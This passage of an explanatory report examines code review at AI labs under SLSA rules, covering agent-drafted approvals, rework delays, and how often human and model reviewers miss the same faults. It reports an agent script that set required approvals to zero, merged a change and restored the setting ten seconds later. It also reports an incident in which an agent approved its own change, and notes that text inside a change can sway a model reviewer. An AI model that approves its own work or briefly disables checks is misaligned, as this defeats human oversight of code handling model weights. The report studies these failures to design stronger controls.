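The other approvals may not reflect a full human reading. One engineer had agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to post the review. The engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". SLSA would count this as a review by a trusted person, since it requires a person's agreement but doesn't regulate how much of the reading that person delegates.

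The conditions a person attaches to an approval can also be lost. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

The agents could change the rule as well as satisfy it, because Manji's account had administrator rights. On 29 September, before continuous enforcement began, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. An auditor who checked the setting before or after would have found it in order. SLSA addresses this by requiring controls to be continuous. If a control lapses even briefly, the organisation can claim it only from a later version of the code onwards.

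In the UK AI Security Institute incident disclosed in August 2026, an agent produced approval for its own change, so a rule that counts approvals also has to verify who gave them. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people approve changes. Separate accounts aren't enough on GitHub, because permission to open a change includes permission to review one. Manji's solution is to list only people as code owners and require one of them to approve. Agents can still comment, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule.

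GitHub now labels Copilot's reviews in the data companies can download, so they are easy to exclude from a count. The label doesn't help when an agent uses a person's account. An early version of SLSA called for authentication, such as a hardware key, that maps to a specific person and resists stolen passwords. But a key used at login proves only who logged in, and an agent can act through the session afterwards. A laboratory could require the reviewer to touch the key again for each approval of code that handles model weights. That would take seconds and show that a person was present, though not that the person had read the code.

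### Approving the same change twice

SLSA requires both people to agree to the final version of a change, so an edit made after approval needs another review. This adds waiting time, and Bashi AI's records show roughly how often it happens.

Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI because somebody had edited the change after approval. This affected 84 of 332 changes, about a quarter. If each new approval took three hours, as in the earlier examples, the average change would wait another 57 minutes. The actual waits may have been much shorter, since agents submitted some of the approvals.

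In 29 of the 106 cases, the edit only brought the change up to date with the main branch. An engineer described approving these again as "close to zero effort" when the author's own code hadn't changed, but the author still has to wait for the approval. Software could compare the two versions and keep the approval if the author's edits were identical, which would save about 16 of the 57 minutes. This needs no language model and no judgement about risk. The comparison would have to be exact, because an attacker could hide an edit in what looks like a routine update. The company would also still need to run its tests on the combined code.

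The median time from opening a change to merging it was 1.0 hour before the company began working under the rule and 21.7 hours afterwards. Manji doesn't attribute the increase to the rule, because the company also changed its tests, began merging changes one at a time and worked through a backlog. The number of changes merged each week nearly tripled over the same period.

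## Whether people and models miss the same faults

Most of these rules specify a number of approvals, but a second approval adds protection only if it catches faults that the first check missed. Long before language models existed, engineers had to consider whether two programs would have the same faults. By the 1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls ran two separately written programs side by side because engineers expected that they would rarely fail together.

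### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested that theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the specification for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

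Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million tests, and six of those never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Programs from both universities shared faults, so the students' local teaching doesn't explain the pattern. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second explanation would apply to code review too, because a change has often passed its tests before a colleague reads it.

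The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents instead of students. The agents ran models from several developers, and 48 of their programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake about circles. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. Redundancy still helped. A majority vote among three programs failed on 131 tests on average, compared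 with 387 for a single program.

These experiments measured mistakes in writing code, not in reviewing it. But a reviewer who would have made the author's mistake is probably more likely to overlook it.

### The chance that both checks miss a fault

Suppose one check misses a fault with probability *p* and another misses it with probability *q*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the fault is

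*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is the chance if the checks are independent, and the second is the adjustment for misses they share. If each check misses 30% of faults, 1,000 faults would turn out like this:

| Correlation (*r*) | Chance that both miss | Faults the first check misses | Of those, faults the second check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 300 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 300 | 105 |
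| 1 | 30% | 300 | 0 |

When the two miss rates are equal, the second check's contribution shrinks in proportion to the correlation *r*, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. The correlation can also be negative, if each check tends to catch the faults the other misses. In this example, no fault would get past both checks if *r* were about −0.43.

A person who only confirms the model's findings catches nothing that the model missed, so the joint miss rate is at least the model's own 30%, however skilled the person is. If the person also wrongly dismisses one in ten of the model's correct findings, and the author repairs only what the person confirms, 37% of the faults get through, which is worse than using the model alone. Anchoring moves a reviewer part of the way towards only confirming what the model found.

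It is hard to tell how common the case is. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 74% said a person always or usually verifies what their AI review tool flags. This check removes false alarms, but it doesn't require anyone to search the rest of the code. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, although 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail.

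A low *r* can mislead when the two miss rates are far apart. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier missed 11% and people missed 86%. *r* was only about 0.09, which looks close to independence, but with those miss rates it could not have exceeded 0.14. People refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. A laboratory can avoid the problem by counting how many of the first check's misses the second one catches.

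### Why different comments do not prove independent misses

People and models often comment on different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, ChatGPT repeated 45 (10%) of the 447 valid points that people had made on 179 GitHub changes. The share rises to 23% if it includes comments that identified the same problem vaguely or proposed another solution.

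The researchers also examined 292 of ChatGPT's additional comments and judged about 40% meaningful and about a quarter not meaningful. Most of the rest were too general to act on. One of the meaningful comments identified a bug that the human reviewers had missed, in which a line meant to shorten one piece of text overwrote a different one.

A comment records only what a reviewer chose to mention, which is part of what the reviewer noticed, so the comments don't establish that a person and a model together would miss very little. About 60% of the points human reviewers raised were requests for refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does. Two people would probably suggest different tidying too, but the study didn't compare human reviewers with each other. The study also used an older model, ChatGPT-4 Turbo, and showed it only one file at a time, although showing it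 more files made it match the human reviewers less often.

A bigger problem is that comments don't reveal the faults that everybody missed. Suppose a person and a model both report ten faults, the person reports another 30 that the model missed, and the model reports another 30 that the person missed. The correlation depends on how many more faults are in the code:

| Faults both missed | Total faults | Correlation (*r*) |
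|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | −0.75 |
| 90 | 160 | 0 |
| 400 | 470 | 0.18 |

The comments are identical in all three rows. Only a test on code with known faults can show which row is right.

### Mistakes that models share

When one model reviews a change written by another, the protection depends on how much their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

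| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't be used for *r* in the formula. They still matter for review because if the author and the reviewer misread a specification in the same way, the reviewer will think the code is correct.

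In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model as 67% correct. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

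Evidence from code suggests the opposite pattern for more capable models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones. This result may differ from the earlier evidence because of the task or the measure, and many of the twelve models were small or old, so it remains unclear whether better models will make more independent reviewers.

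The programs failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Nogueira and colleagues report this overlap as a score equal to *r* times the square root of one less than the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests per problem, their average score of 2.04 corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.7. For pairs of different models, *r* ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, so the overlap depended heavily on which models were paired. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

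Mixing models helped, but only to a limited extent. When five programs from the same model voted on each answer, reliability improved by 24% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. For groups that included different models, the figure was 44%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution, or telling it to reason step by step, made almost no difference.

### When a model reviews its own code

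A model can recognise some of its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a theorem prover to confirm that 89 pieces of model-written code were vulnerable, then asked each model to review its own code for security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 vulnerabilities (79%). They evidently had the information needed to avoid most of these weaknesses but did not use it when writing the code. The instruction to look for security problems probably helped, and an ordinary review might find fewer.

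Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, tested a subtler kind of fault. They asked eleven models to convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3 without changing what the programs do. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, so code that looks the same can behave differently. Each model then judged its own conversions without being told whose they were. In this part of the test, the models approved 83 (32%) of the 262 conversions that had changed a program's behaviour.

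The models varied widely around that average. About half approved none of their faulty conversions, while one approved all of them. In one case that model correctly explained how division differs between the two versions, then concluded that the program's behaviour was unchanged. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a published average applies to the model it uses. The low miss rates also don't show how many correct conversions the same models would have rejected. Most of the models were older, and the programs were no longer than ten lines.

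Reddy and colleagues found that the same programs tended to be hard for different models to convert, with an average correlation of 0.52 between models, so changing the reviewer might not have solved the problem.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by a model from another developer. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets and submitted a final version, without being able to run the code.

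| Author | Reviewer | Faulty solutions repaired | Working solutions broken | Change in share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | +12.9 points |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +18.1 points |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | none |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −8.6 points |

Claude repaired more of Codex's faulty solutions than Codex did, but Codex repaired no more of Claude's than Claude did, and it broke 13 of Claude's working solutions. If a model from a different developer helped mainly because it was independent, both pairings should have helped. Xiang and colleagues think the reviewer's ability relative to the author's matters, as earlier research on code repair also suggests. However, the test included only ten faulty solutions from Claude, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from independence. A reviewer that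 could only comment couldn't have broken the working solutions, though checking its mistaken objections would have taken time.

### Choosing a reviewer from another developer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a new session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using models from two developers.

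Song planted the errors, so we know that both models missed 65 of them. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, which gives an *r* of about 0.31. This figure is rough because software matched the findings with the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand, and because the mixed pair was among the most successful that Song tried. Only ten of the documents were code, and on those Claude scored higher than any other developer's model on a measure that combines precision and recall.

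Some who recommend a separate reviewer also sell one. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey that Kerner reports. According to that survey, 47% of respondents' organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote, which makes a separate product look necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite interest, since each offers both a coding agent and a reviewer built on its own models.

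*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports mixed results, although Dong also has an interest in the outcome, having built a product that prevents one company's models from both writing and reviewing code. Dong tested reviewers on 110 faulty programs and 150 correct ones, with eight readings of each program. The faulty programs had all passed the tests their author could see, so their faults were harder than average to catch.

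| What counts as flagging a program | Reviewer | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding serious enough to block it | Other company's model | 30% | 16% |
| A finding serious enough to block it | Stronger model from the author's company | about 4% | 3% |
| Any finding | Other company's model | 35% | 19% |
| Any finding | Stronger model from the author's company | 59% | 34% |

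The other company's model found far more faults under the first rule and far fewer under the second. The model from the author's company evidently found many problems but rarely rated them serious enough to block a program. Dong warns that the comparison doesn't measure the models' ability, partly because the two ran with different settings. A laboratory that compared two reviewers only by how often they blocked a change could mistake a difference in strictness for a difference in what they find.

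*The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that text inside a change can sway a model reviewer, so using a model from a different developer doesn't remove every shared weakness.

A check that works differently from a model may be more independent of it than a second model would be. In another of Dong's tests, on scientific data, a program that applied rules from the data's documentation caught 92 of 140 planted faults, and a model caught 65. They missed 28 of the same faults, close to the 26 expected if their misses were independent, so *r* was about 0.07. This is only loosely comparable with Song's 0.31 because the faults were different. In a test on research reports, a program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 reports with inconsistencies but none of the 25 in which the results were consistently false. The model flagged 23 of those 25.

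People can also contribute knowledge of what the code is for. Three families of models all failed to flag 57 of the 110 faulty programs in any reading. In 44 of the 57, two models used as raters agreed that the specification didn't settle what the program should do. Neither a stronger model nor one from another developer could reliably find such a fault from the code and specification alone, but a colleague who knew the program's purpose might recognise it immediately.
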